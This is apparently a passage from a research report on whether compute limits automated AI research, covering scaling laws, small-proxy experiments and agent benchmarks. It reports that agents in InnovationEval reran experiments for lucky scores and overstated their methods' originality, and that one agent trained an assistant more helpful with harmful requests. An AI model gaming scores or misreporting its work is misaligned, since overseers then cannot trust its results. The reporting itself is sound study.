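*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson et al., 2024) examined 650 notable models. Among the quarter that used the most compute for their time, the share produced by academic groups fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. In papers at a leading conference in 2021, teams with industry ties reported hardware five times as powerful as other teams did. According to Pantheon Insights, industry produced more than 90% of all notable models in 2025.

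Research groups' choice of topics tells us more about research than counts of large models, which mostly show who can afford to train them. Across 25 subfields from 2012 to 2021, a 10% rise in the use of compute-related words was associated with a 1.7% fall in the share of papers written only by academics, and a 2.8% fall in language modeling. Academics turned instead to models that companies had released. The number of conference papers studying Google's language model BERT rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021.

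The sudden rise of deep learning gives some evidence on whether compute affects research output. A study by Ahmed and Wahed, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Is AI centralizing research influence?* (2020), estimated how publication would have developed without deep learning. It found that large firms and elite universities gained at the expense of lower-ranked universities, and it attributed the divergence to compute. But elite universities also attract stronger researchers, so comparing universities by rank doesn't isolate the effect of compute.

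Researchers complained less about compute than these trends suggest. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita et al., 2024) reports a 2022 survey of more than 500 AI researchers in the United States. Of the respondents, 90% rated talent as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant project, and 52% said the same of large amounts of compute. If their budgets doubled, about half would hire people first and about a fifth would buy compute first. Academics and industry researchers reported similar numbers of GPU-hours, although an hour on an older chip provides less computation.

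But people answer such questions about the projects they chose. Someone who gave up on training language models years ago may never have to reject a project for lack of compute. The heaviest users of compute, who most resemble the staff of a frontier laboratory, did want more. The survey also predates ChatGPT's release.

Universities still contribute ideas that need little model training to develop. For example, researchers at Stanford developed FlashAttention, a speed-up that commercial developers adopted. The move away from compute-heavy topics therefore shows that access to chips affects what researchers work on, but not that academics discover less per person on the topics they keep.

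### What else differs between the groups

Comparisons of research groups overstate the effect of compute, because the laboratories with the most compute also pay the most and so attract more talented researchers. Some of this difference in talent is due to compute, though. Wang notes that Chinese researchers move to the United States partly because they can use more chips there. An automated laboratory wouldn't lose talent this way, since it could run the same AI researcher however many chips it had left for experiments.

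Selection effects bias the comparison the other way, in DeepSeek's favor. DeepSeek is famous because it succeeded, and a fair comparison would also include every company with similar resources that discovered nothing notable. DeepSeek also publishes its methods, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep most of theirs secret. A count of known discoveries per researcher would therefore favor DeepSeek even if its rivals had found more.

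The comparison can't yield a value for σ, because it is biased in both directions and there is no reliable count of discoveries. It does rule out the view that every useful discovery requires experiments at OpenAI's scale, since MLA did not. It gives little support to the opposite view that chips hardly matter. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and companies behind the frontier have had stronger models to learn from throughout that time. A leading laboratory in a software intelligence explosion would have no one ahead of it to copy, so the short lag of today's followers is weak evidence of how fast that laboratory could progress on fixed hardware.

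## Whether small experiments predict large training runs

A company with few chips has to test its ideas on small models and hope that the results hold for large ones. A leading laboratory with a million automated researchers and no new chips would be in much the same position.

A researcher choosing between two attention layers only needs small models to rank them in the same order as large models would. The researcher also needs to know how large the gain will be at full scale to decide whether the better layer is worth months of engineering. *Predictable Scaling* (2026) lists conditions under which small tests can do both. Repeated runs have to agree, the better option has to stay better at full scale, and a consistent and fairly simple rule has to relate the gap between the options at small scale to the gap at full scale.

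### Extrapolating from a series of small runs

A *scaling law* is a formula for how a model's prediction error falls as its training compute C grows. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the usual form:

prediction error = E + A × C^(−α)

E is the error that remains however much compute is used, and the rest is avoidable. Researchers train a series of models of increasing size, find the values of E, A and α that best fit the results, and use them to calculate the error at the scale they care about.

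Suppose the avoidable error is C^(−0.10) with the old attention layer and 1.1 × C^(−0.12) with the new one, where C = 1 is the smallest run:

| Compute | Avoidable error, old layer | Avoidable error, new layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.100 |
| 10 | 0.794 | 0.834 |
| 100 | 0.631 | 0.633 |
| 1,000 | 0.501 | 0.480 |
| 10,000 | 0.398 | 0.364 |

The old layer has lower error in every test up to C = 100, but the curves cross at about 117. At 10,000, the old layer would need 2.4 times as much compute to match the new one. A researcher who tests at a single small size would drop the new layer, while one who fits curves to runs of both layers at 1, 10 and 100 would keep it. Those six runs together use about 2% of the compute of one run at 10,000. However, extrapolation magnifies mistakes. If the new layer's error at 100 came out 5% too high by chance, a curve through its results at 1 and 100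 would wrongly favor the old layer at 10,000.

*RoboJEPA* (2026) found a crossing like this between two ways of finishing the training of models that predict how a robot's surroundings will change. The more expensive method overtook the cheaper one at about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, or roughly $1,000 of compute.

Scaling laws for language models date from 2020, and their accuracy has improved since. *Skaling* (2026) predicted the results of 112 high-compute runs from lower-compute ones with an average error of 0.60%, about a quarter of the error of the formula behind Chinchilla scaling. *ArchSpace* (2026) reports 0.33% on its own larger runs. But *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2% change in error can correspond to 40% of the compute. At that rate, an error of 0.60% corresponds to about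 12% of the compute. Forecasts with that error are accurate enough to plan the budget for a run, but too imprecise to confirm that a change saves 10% of compute, unless the forecasts with and without the change are wrong in the same direction.

Forecasts from very small models are much less precise. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a scaling law to models with 14 and 30 million parameters and used it to make predictions for models up to 20 times larger. The typical error was about 8%, which would correspond to nearly a fivefold difference in compute.

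### Getting the settings right

Small experiments are often unreliable because researchers haven't tuned the models' *hyperparameters* well. These are settings chosen before training, such as the *learning rate*, which controls how far each step moves the model's parameters. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, they couldn't estimate a law. With 64 combinations they got a rough estimate, and with 256 they got an accurate one.

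Small models need this much tuning because they are more sensitive to hyperparameters. In a random search, 7.9% of hyperparameter combinations came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. But a 4-million-parameter model trains in under an hour on one chip, so 256 runs cost at most about $500.

Lourie and colleagues then tried their method on the old question of whether a transformer layer should stabilize its numbers before or after its main calculation. The field took nearly three years to settle on "before". The team's experiments favored the same answer and used about as much compute as five runs of a billion-parameter model. But in the fitted curves, "before" stayed ahead only if both designs shared the same floor E, and "after" eventually did better if each had its own. The team therefore relied partly on the fact that "after" was harder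 to tune. They also knew the accepted answer in advance, so the result is less convincing than settling an open question would have been.

A laboratory can't try 256 combinations of settings on its largest model, so it needs a way to calculate the best settings for that model from those of a small one. *Maximal update parameterization* (μP), which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, does this for models of different widths. Each number in a layer is computed from a weighted sum of all the numbers in the previous layer. With Adam, the usual method of updating the parameters, the changes to the terms of that sum tend to have the same sign, so in a layer 16 times wider the sum changes 16 times as much per step. μP compensates by dividing the learning rate by 16, so if 0.01 works best at a width of 256, the researcher uses 0.000625 at a width of 4,096.

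In the original work on μP, researchers tuned a 40-million-parameter model and transferred its settings to a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. According to *Towards Guided Descent* (2025), the tuning took 7% of the compute for the full run. But μP originally covered only changes in width. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) extended it to depth and batch size, and found that the best settings still need adjusting for longer runs. In *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), settings converted with μP worked well for image models about as deep as the test model, but poorly for a much deeper one.

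The rule also depends on the method of updating parameters. For one version of Muon, the method that sped up the NanoGPT speedrun, a layer 16 times wider needs a learning rate 4 times lower, according to *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026). Using the wrong learning rate can make a good idea appear to fail at scale. One group had found that Muon trained models twice as efficiently as the standard method up to 1.5 billion parameters, while another saw its advantage shrink from 1.4-fold to 1.1-fold by 1.2 billion. Qiu and colleagues found that Muon kept an advantage of about 1.4-fold from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when they used the correct scaling rules, but quickly lost it when they used incorrect ones. The small experiments had correctly shown that Muon was more efficient, and at least part of the disagreement probably came from poor settings in the large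 ones.

### Choosing training data

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, ran the most thorough public test of how often small runs pick the better option. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets with different sources and filters. They used three random starting points for each combination, for a total of 1,050 models and about 820,000 GPU-hours. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better 1-billion-parameter model.

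Predictions from models with 150 million parameters were correct for about 80% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Training each of these models took about 2% as much compute as training a billion-parameter model. Eight ways of fitting scaling laws did no better for the same compute, so allowing for crossing curves didn't help here. Some of the mistakes were probably on pairs that were nearly tied, since repeated billion-parameter runs on the same text could differ by about two percentage points.

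Small tests with an accuracy of 80% can be useful because a laboratory can run many of them. With enough compute to train two models of a billion parameters each, it could instead test about 90 texts at the smaller size. If the quality of the texts and the errors of the tests are both normally distributed, the text that scored best would on average be about three and a half times as far above the average text in quality as the better of two texts tested at full size.

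In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) improved on this without using more chips. They noticed that a slight change in the learning rate could reverse which of two texts looked better in a small model. At a very low learning rate, the result depends mostly on whether a text moves the model in a useful direction, and less on how well the rate happens to suit that text. They cut the learning rate of a 125-million-parameter model to a thirtieth of the usual value or less and used the model to rank 23 texts. The rank correlation with carefully tuned billion-parameter models rose above 0.95, which corresponds to ranking roughly 90% of pairs correctly.

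Choices of fine-tuning data seem to transfer about as well. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists scores for seven selections of data on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Of the 21 pairs of selections, 17 had the same order at both sizes.

### Abilities that small models lack

A small model that fails every question on a test can't show which training method would help a large model pass it. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved predictably on only 18 of them as the models' prediction error fell. On the others, scores jumped, got worse, or followed no clear trend.

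Better measurement solves part of this problem. A model that raises the probability of the right answer from 5% to 10% has improved, even though it still gets the question wrong. When Magnusson and colleagues measured these probabilities in the small models, runs with 0.01% of the compute predicted more than 80% of pairs correctly on several benchmarks, including two tests of programming. On two mathematics tests, the predictions remained close to chance. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) used a related measure on a model with 1 billion parameters to predict the reasoning scores of models with 13 and 32 billion. Its predictions were better than those from ordinary tests on models 7 to 13 times larger than the small one.

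In reinforcement learning, a model that lacks an ability also can't learn, because it never succeeds and so gets no reward. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model initially produced the target text 0.3% of the time, and a 7-billion-parameter model did so 3.5% of the time. If all the tasks were equally hard and each model made 16 attempts per task, the small model would succeed at least once on about 5% of the tasks and the larger one on 43%. A good training method could therefore easily look useless when tested on the small model.

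### Reinforcement learning

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on finding out whether reinforcement learning is predictable. They fitted this curve to a model's score on problems kept out of training:

score = R + (A − R) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

The curve has four parameters: R is the starting score, A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. For an 8-billion-parameter model training on mathematics, the curve was fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and used to predict the next 50,000. It predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the score leveled off near 0.65. An ordinary power law fitted to the same data predicted a perfect score of 1.0. In three repeated runs of a smaller experiment, the estimated ceiling varied by about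 0.02.

The forecast was accurate, but it used half the compute of the full run. It was also for the same model, so it doesn't show whether results from a small model predict those of a large one. To compare methods, the team used runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, about a sixth of the largest. Shorter tests can mislead because these curves also cross. Small batches did better early on but reached a lower ceiling, while letting the model write longer answers slowed learning at first but raised the ceiling.

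The forecasts may also be less reliable outside mathematics. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted similar curves and found that the curves' reliability depended on the mix of training problems and the subject of the test. It also gave a Qwen and a Gemma model the same mathematical training, and on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse.

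Small models have done worse at predicting how the methods themselves rank. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared eight methods on Qwen models of several sizes. Five of the methods have results at both 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and nine of the ten possible pairs of those five changed order between the two sizes. SimPO went from last at the smaller size, with 38.7% on a test of school mathematics, to first at the larger size, with 85.8%.

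This reversal may partly reflect how the test was scored. One model got 10.7% when answers had to follow a strict format and 62.9% when they didn't, and SimPO's answers at 7 billion parameters were unusually well formatted. On a harder mathematics test, the methods differed by only about half a percentage point at 1.5 billion parameters. Li's study also covers just one family of models. The study is a good reason to distrust small tests of post-training methods, but weak evidence that the methods' rankings usually reverse.

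A small experiment can also identify a better method but underestimate how much it will help a larger model. *Composition-RL* (2026), which combines existing training problems into harder ones, improved average scores by 3.3% in a 4-billion-parameter model and 10.5% in a 30-billion-parameter one.

Researchers know least about training agents on long tasks, which Khatri and colleagues left for future work. According to *Elastic Horizon* (2026), Hilton and colleagues found in 2023 that longer tasks multiply the compute needed by a constant without changing how quickly further compute helps. If this held for today's agents, researchers could learn a good deal about long tasks from tests on short ones. But *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best results in the game Craftax didn't follow a single power law throughout training, and it argues that no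 such law holds for every environment. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that even agents that have finished training can have similar scores early in a long task but make very different gains later.

### Faults that appear only at scale

Large training runs sometimes fail with settings that caused no trouble in smaller ones. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman and colleagues, 2023) describes two such faults. In one, the scores that attention layers give to earlier words grow too large. In the other, the model's raw output scores drift away from the probabilities they should represent. Wortsman and colleagues reproduced both faults in small models by raising the learning rate, and the remedies used in large runs also worked in the small models. In two cases, they could predict a fault before it occurred by tracking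 how the model's internal values grew with model size.

A more recent paper, *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (2026), does something similar for reinforcement learning. It describes versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash cut down to 64 or 32 experts, which engineers can use to reproduce faults cheaply. Rewards rose during training in both versions, as in the full model, and the 64-expert version tracked the full model more closely.

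These methods work best for faults that engineers already know about. Khatri and colleagues found that their initial training method became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours because too many answers hit the length limit. With a shorter run, they would have had no reason to look for this. Problems that arise from connecting tens of thousands of chips also can't appear on a few hundred.

### How much research could move to small runs

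Suppose a laboratory has 100 possible changes to pretraining. Testing each with 1% of the compute used for the GPT-4.5 run would cost about $350 million in total. Testing each with 0.01% would cost $3.5 million, and retesting the best ten with 1% would add $35 million, so the two-stage approach would cost 89% less. Stopping weak runs early could save more. If the small tests correctly rank 80% of pairs of changes and their errors are random, the best change would be among those ten roughly 85% of the time.

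An accuracy of 80% is probably a reasonable estimate for training data and for well-tuned optimizers. It is too optimistic for new model designs, because small tests systematically undervalue changes whose benefits grow with scale. Comparing how fast each design improves with scale would help, but it requires careful tuning and models of several sizes. The largest models in *DataDecide* used about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, very roughly 1/250,000 of the GPT-4.5 run, and no public study has checked whether 80% accuracy holds for a target that large.

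Small experiments could replace much less of the work on reinforcement learning than on pretraining. The reliable forecasts of reinforcement learning runs so far used between a third and a half of the full run's compute, and small models are poor substitutes for large ones on tasks where they rarely succeed. Since companies are using a growing share of their compute for reinforcement learning, the compute saved on pretraining experiments will matter less over time.

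Small runs could therefore reduce the constraint that near-frontier experiments place on pretraining research by about a factor of ten, but they wouldn't remove it. The ten tests on the shortlist still account for 91% of the cost. Screening more ideas also brings diminishing returns. Screening 1,000 changes instead of 100 would cost another $31.5 million, and if the extra ideas were as good on average as the first hundred, the best of the 1,000 would be only about 30% further above the average than the best of the 100.

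## Choosing experiments well under a fixed compute budget

Even if each experiment uses little compute, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips has to decide which experiments to run and when to stop one that is going badly. Statisticians have developed useful rules for both decisions. Several groups have also given AI agents research problems and a limited amount of compute. The results show how well today's agents make these choices and whether more chips would have helped them.

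### What an experiment is worth

The *value of information* of an experiment is how much better a decision turns out, on average, when the researcher knows the result. If no possible result would change the decision, the value is zero.

Suppose a laboratory is about to start a $350 million training run and is deciding whether to use the new attention layer. Its researchers think the layer has a 30% chance of saving 5% of the run's cost ($17.5 million) and a 70% chance of wasting 3% ($10.5 million). Adopting it untested would lose $2.1 million on average, so without more evidence they would leave it out. A near-frontier test costs $3.5 million and, for simplicity, is always right. A test one ten-thousandth the size of the full run costs $35,000 and is right 80% of the time.

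| Plan | Average spending on tests | Average gain after paying for tests |
|---|---|---|
| No test, leave the layer out | 0 | 0 |
| Large test | $3.5 million | $1.75 million |
| Small test | $35,000 | $2.70 million |
| Small test, then the large one if the layer passes | $1.4 million | $2.84 million |

If the layer fails the small test, the chance that it works drops to 10%. A large test is then worth $1.7 million, less than it costs. If the layer passes, the chance rises to 63% and the large test is worth $3.9 million, slightly more than it costs. But adding the large test raises the average gain by only $140,000 and uses $1.3 million more compute, so a laboratory short of chips would probably find a better use for them.

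*Bayesian optimization* applies the same reasoning to a long series of experiments. After each result, the software updates a statistical model that gives a predicted score m and an uncertainty s for every setting nobody has tried. A common rule is to choose the setting with the highest expected improvement over the best score so far, b:

expected improvement = (m − b) × Φ(z) + s × φ(z), where z = (m − b)/s

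Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the density of the normal distribution. If the best score so far is 70, a setting predicted to score 71 with an uncertainty of 1 has an expected improvement of 1.1. A setting predicted to score 69 with an uncertainty of 5 has an expected improvement of 1.5, so it is the better experiment even though it will probably score lower. But if the second setting takes twice as much compute, the first has a higher expected improvement per unit of compute.

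The method works well for tuning a few numerical settings, but it can't produce a new attention layer. It also loses some of its advantage when many experiments run at once, because each choice depends on earlier results.

### Stopping weak candidates early

*Successive halving* starts many candidates on a small budget, drops the worst, and gives the survivors more. Despite the name, researchers often keep a third instead of half. With 81 candidates and a full run costing 81 units of compute, the stages are:

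| Stage | Candidates | Units for each | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

The whole procedure uses 405 units of compute, while running all 81 candidates in full uses 6,561, about 16 times as much. If the laboratory saves the partly trained models and continues training them instead of starting again, the total falls to 297.

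This works only if early rankings persist. The best candidate has to survive four cuts, and with a 90% chance of surviving each, it wins only 66% of the time. The main problem is candidates that start slowly. An early cut could have dropped the larger batches that eventually won in Khatri and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments. A variant called Hyperband reduces this risk by repeating the procedure with fewer candidates and longer first stages. For 81 candidates, it uses roughly five times as much compute, still under a third of what running all of them in full would take.

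AI agents often miss much simpler chances to stop a run early. In *ComputeWise*, Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 which of nine optimizers (methods for updating a model's parameters) met a fixed standard for speed and accuracy. Eight of them visibly failed within half an hour of training. A careful engineer would have stopped those and finished in 4 hours on the four available GPUs. The agent ran all fifty possible training runs to the end, which took 19 hours. It got the right answer and spent about $2 on inference and $520 on GPU time.

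Across eight models and nine tasks, agents spent 52% of their GPU time on work needed for the answer and 22% on unneeded work, and left the GPUs idle for the other 26%. Telling agents to keep every GPU busy raised the share of unneeded work. Across five models, agents wrote down beforehand which early results would make other runs unnecessary, and ordinary code then stopped those runs. This removed over 80% of the extra time.

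Pakhomov and colleagues chose tasks on which agents waste time, so 52% is probably too low for research in general. Even if that figure were accurate, raising it to 100% would less than double the number of useful experiments. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45 for compute, that increase would speed up software progress by about a third, and a laboratory could make this gain only once.

Some systems already keep their chips busy. *Athanor* (2026) describes a four-day project in which GPUs sat idle waiting for an agent less than 1% of the time. The agents' inference made up 9% of the $11,800 total cost. But busy chips can still be doing unneeded work, as the optimizer example shows.

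### Automated search loops

When a computer can score every attempt, the cycle of proposing, testing and selecting can run without people. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, uses a language model to propose changes to a program. An automatic test scores each new version, and the system gives the best ones back to the model as a basis for further changes. It runs the tests that need little compute first and drops weak versions before the more demanding tests, much as in successive halving. An AlphaEvolve search typically takes thousands of proposals, whereas FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system, took millions.

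One AlphaEvolve search made a piece of code used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. A 1% saving on a training run the size of GPT-4.5's is worth $3.5 million, enough for one near-frontier experiment. Finding such a saving takes little compute because the system only has to time the code, not train a model with it.

Other loops do train a model for every trial. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy let an agent change the training code of a small language model for about two days. It tried roughly 700 changes, each in a run of about five minutes on one H100 chip, and found about 20 that helped. Together they cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 by 11%. Prime Intellect's agents used far more compute on the NanoGPT speedrun and gained much less:

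| Automated search | Trials | GPU-hours | Gain | Chip cost per 1% gained, at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's agent | about 700 | about 58 | 11% less training time | about $11 |
| Prime Intellect's agents | about 10,000 | about 14,000 | 2% fewer training steps | about $14,000 |

The gains aren't strictly comparable, but that can't explain a cost difference of more than a thousandfold. The cost per improvement depends heavily on how much work people have already put into the target, and both the speedrun and leading laboratories' training code are highly tuned.

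Prime Intellect also compared AI models on the speedrun with equal budgets of time, experiments or output tokens. Anthropic's Fable and Opus 5 led on every measure, and ranking the models by experiments instead of hours hardly changed the order. So the better agents weren't ahead just because they ran more experiments. Several models also found that they could compare two training recipes with less compute by starting both from the same random seed, so that luck affects them similarly. If this cuts the noise in a comparison to a third, the agent needs a ninth as many runs.

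### Research problems without an obvious next step

Search loops improve something that already works. Owen and Bye built InnovationEval to test whether agents can discover a new method, and its first results came out in October 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 had to develop a language-model post-training technique that beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

The standard of comparison was SDPO, a method that human researchers published in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), after the models' training data ended. Usually, a model doing reinforcement learning on programming problems learns only whether each attempt succeeded. SDPO also uses feedback such as error messages. The model reviews its attempt alongside the feedback, and training moves it toward what it would have written with that feedback.

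On a generous reading, Sol's best method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But the method slowed training, and at equal training time its legitimate improvement was only 15% of SDPO's gain. Even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models reran near-identical experiments in the hope of a lucky score, and both described their methods as more original than they were.

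More compute probably wouldn't have made either attempt succeed. Neither agent had a promising idea that it lacked the compute to test, and both were already using compute on reruns from which they could learn nothing. Better ideas wouldn't have been enough either, because the agents also needed to be better at making an idea work and at telling a bad idea from a bad implementation. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the paper's method, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it and gave up after several bad results.

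In ResearchArena, a test from May 2026, three agents chose their own questions, ran experiments and wrote papers in 13 areas of computer science (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*). None of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference. About half relied on too few experiments, for example using only one small dataset or a single random seed.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a lack of compute explained why some papers had too few experiments. They repeated the eight GPU-based topics with one agent, OpenAI's Codex, on H100 chips instead of an older and slower A6000. The average review score fell from 4.50 to 4.26 out of 10, and they concluded that compute was not the bottleneck.

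The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment is weak. The paper describes the new hardware as eight H100s in one place and one H100 in another. It says the two sets of runs had "matched" budgets, which presumably means equal time, since matching total compute would remove the difference being tested. With three papers per topic, a drop of about a quarter of a point could easily be chance. Still, the results don't show the large improvement one would expect if a shortage of chips had been limiting Codex.

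In other tests, agents left compute unused. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, gave ten AI models 1,000 GPU-hours each to turn the same base model into a good assistant. Models that used more GPU-hours did not tend to get better results. GPU-hours used had a rank correlation of −0.21 with people's ratings of the assistants and −0.01 with progress on benchmarks. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 19 GPU-hours, and people preferred its assistant to two that were made with about 1,000 GPU-hours each.

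With only ten agents, these correlations could hide a moderate benefit from compute. The agents also differed in ability, and a struggling agent may use more compute because it is struggling. Single attempts are better evidence. GPT-6 Astra, which produced the best assistant, submitted its final version after 43 of the 144 hours, then kept training for the remaining four days without beating it. For GLM-5.3, good engineering mattered more than compute. It spent seven hours dealing with memory errors, then wrote its own training program, which ran about seven times faster.

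In a test of open-ended research that R&D World describes, AI agents set up GPUs and ran hundreds of experiments without help. But they struggled to decide which hypothesis was worth a week of compute and to notice when an approach had failed.

### The same AI model with more chips

Comparing different agents can't separate the effect of chips from the effect of ability. The best test with a fixed AI model comes from Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, who entered an agent system in 30 past machine learning competitions from the website Kaggle. The system keeps a shared pool of solutions, and its agents repeatedly pick a good one and try to improve it. The scores give the average percentage of human entrants it would have beaten, with standard errors of about 3 to 4 points:

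| Set-up | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0, 1 GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Gemini 3.0, 4 GPUs | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| Gemini 3.0, 8 GPUs | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 3.0, 8 GPUs, no shared solutions | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Gemini 3.0, 8 GPUs, agents score their own work | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Gemini 3.1, 8 GPUs | 71.7 | 81.5 | 83.1 |

Going from one GPU to four helped a lot, but going from four to eight made almost no difference after the first few hours. How the system used its experiments mattered as much as how many it ran. Without shared solutions, eight GPUs ended up barely ahead of one. When agents scored their own work instead of being scored on a fixed hidden test, eight GPUs did no better after 24 hours than one GPU did with the hidden test, because lucky or faulty measurements sent the search in the wrong direction.

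Switching from Gemini 3.0 to Gemini 3.1 helped about as much as using eight times the compute. Gemini 3.1 reached a score of 71.7 after 24 GPU-hours, while Gemini 3.0 needed 192 GPU-hours to reach nearly the same score. A formula that Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted to the results predicts that Gemini 3.0 would need about 65 GPUs to match what Gemini 3.1 achieved in a day with eight, though this extrapolates far beyond the hardware they tested.

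The test can't separate the effect of compute from the effect of labor, because every GPU came with its own agent. The large gain from one to four GPUs may be partly due to the extra agents, and the lack of gain from four to eight suggests that neither compute nor labor was scarce by then. A clean test would give one agent eight GPUs, or have eight agents share one GPU.

*ResearchGym* (2026) found a plateau similar to the one in the table. Its agents stopped making much progress after about nine hours and used further compute on retries and repeated work. But newer agents make better use of long budgets. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn found that 43% of Fable 5.1's attempts improved during the last 10 of their 40 GPU-hours, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

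In most of these tests, better ideas and more careful work would have helped more than extra chips. The results are better evidence about today's agents than about whether compute limits automated research. If labor and compute are complements, extra chips add little until researchers are good enough to use them. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly lists compute among the bottlenecks that could remain after agents acquire better judgment. All these experiments were tiny by the standards of a leading laboratory. InnovationEval's entire budget of 3,000 GPU-hours is less than a fifth of what a single test at one ten-thousandth the scale of the GPT-4.5 run would use.

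### Alignment research

Research on making AI systems behave as intended can sometimes avoid the compute limit because its experiments are small. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents at Anthropic had reduced ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

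The failures were measurable and the models were small, so an agent could test one remedy after another without waiting for a large training run. If one attempt took five GPU-hours, a thousand attempts would cost about $10,000, less than a third of the price of one test at a ten-thousandth of GPT-4.5's scale. Producing harmful behavior to study can also take little compute. In *RSI Arena*, whose instructions didn't mention safety, Gemini 3.8 Flash used 19 GPU-hours to train an assistant that gave far more help with harmful requests than the base model did.

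Many alignment experiments don't require training a frontier model. A researcher can test whether a released model deceives its users using only inference. Fixing the problem may take a short round of extra training.

The savings are smaller when nobody can measure the failure well. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of their tasks, so the AI models had to build their own measures of progress. Claude Opus 5.0 needed slightly less compute than the best human experts to reach a given score when it could see the scoring method, and nearly twice as much when it couldn't. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the effect, but it makes sense that a researcher with a poor measure would waste experiments. Some of the most serious alignment problems are hard to measure because a model that hides its aims may behave well during tests.

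Compute limits alignment research most when a remedy has to work on the largest models. For example, the Claude agents' method for weak supervision didn't transfer cleanly to production scale. A small model may also be incapable of the dangerous behavior being studied, such as keeping up a deception over a long task. Testing a method that changes how a frontier model learns from the start can take as much compute as testing a new model design.

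Even there, a company can relieve the shortage by changing its priorities. Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6% of its AI research compute in July 2026. Doubling that share would reduce the compute for its other research by about 6%, which would slow that research by about 3%, assuming Greenblatt's exponent for compute.

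## Whether better researchers need fewer experiments

In the tests on old Kaggle competitions, Gemini 3.1 reached nearly the same score as Gemini 3.0 with an eighth of the GPU time. People who expect fast progress on fixed hardware think the same would happen in AI research generally. A more capable researcher drops bad ideas before testing them, designs runs that answer more than one question, finds bugs before they ruin a week of training, and can sometimes work out a result from theory.

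If they are right, better researchers can raise the ceiling in the CES formula, which adding more researchers can't do. Learning three times as much from each chip has the same effect as having three times as many chips, so it triples the ceiling.

### How modest gains multiply

The number of improvements a team finds per GPU-hour is a product of four factors:

improvements per GPU-hour = experiments per GPU-hour × share that work as intended × ideas tested per experiment × share of ideas worth keeping

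Suppose an ordinary team has 1,000 GPU-hours and a better team does 30% better on each factor:

| | Ordinary team | Better team |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments (smaller runs, stopped sooner) | 10 | 13 |
| Share that work as intended | 70% | 91% |
| Ideas tested per experiment | 1 | 1.3 |
| Share of ideas worth keeping | 10% | 13% |
| Improvements found | 0.7 | 2.0 |

Four gains of 30% nearly triple the output, but some factors have more room to grow than others. Eliminating every bug would increase this team's output by a factor of 1.4 at most, while perfect judgment about which ideas to test would increase it tenfold.

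The gains also overlap. Once a team has thrown out the obviously bad ideas, the remaining ones are harder to tell apart. And bugs matter less in the largest runs, because developers have usually caught them at smaller scale.

### What AI researchers expect

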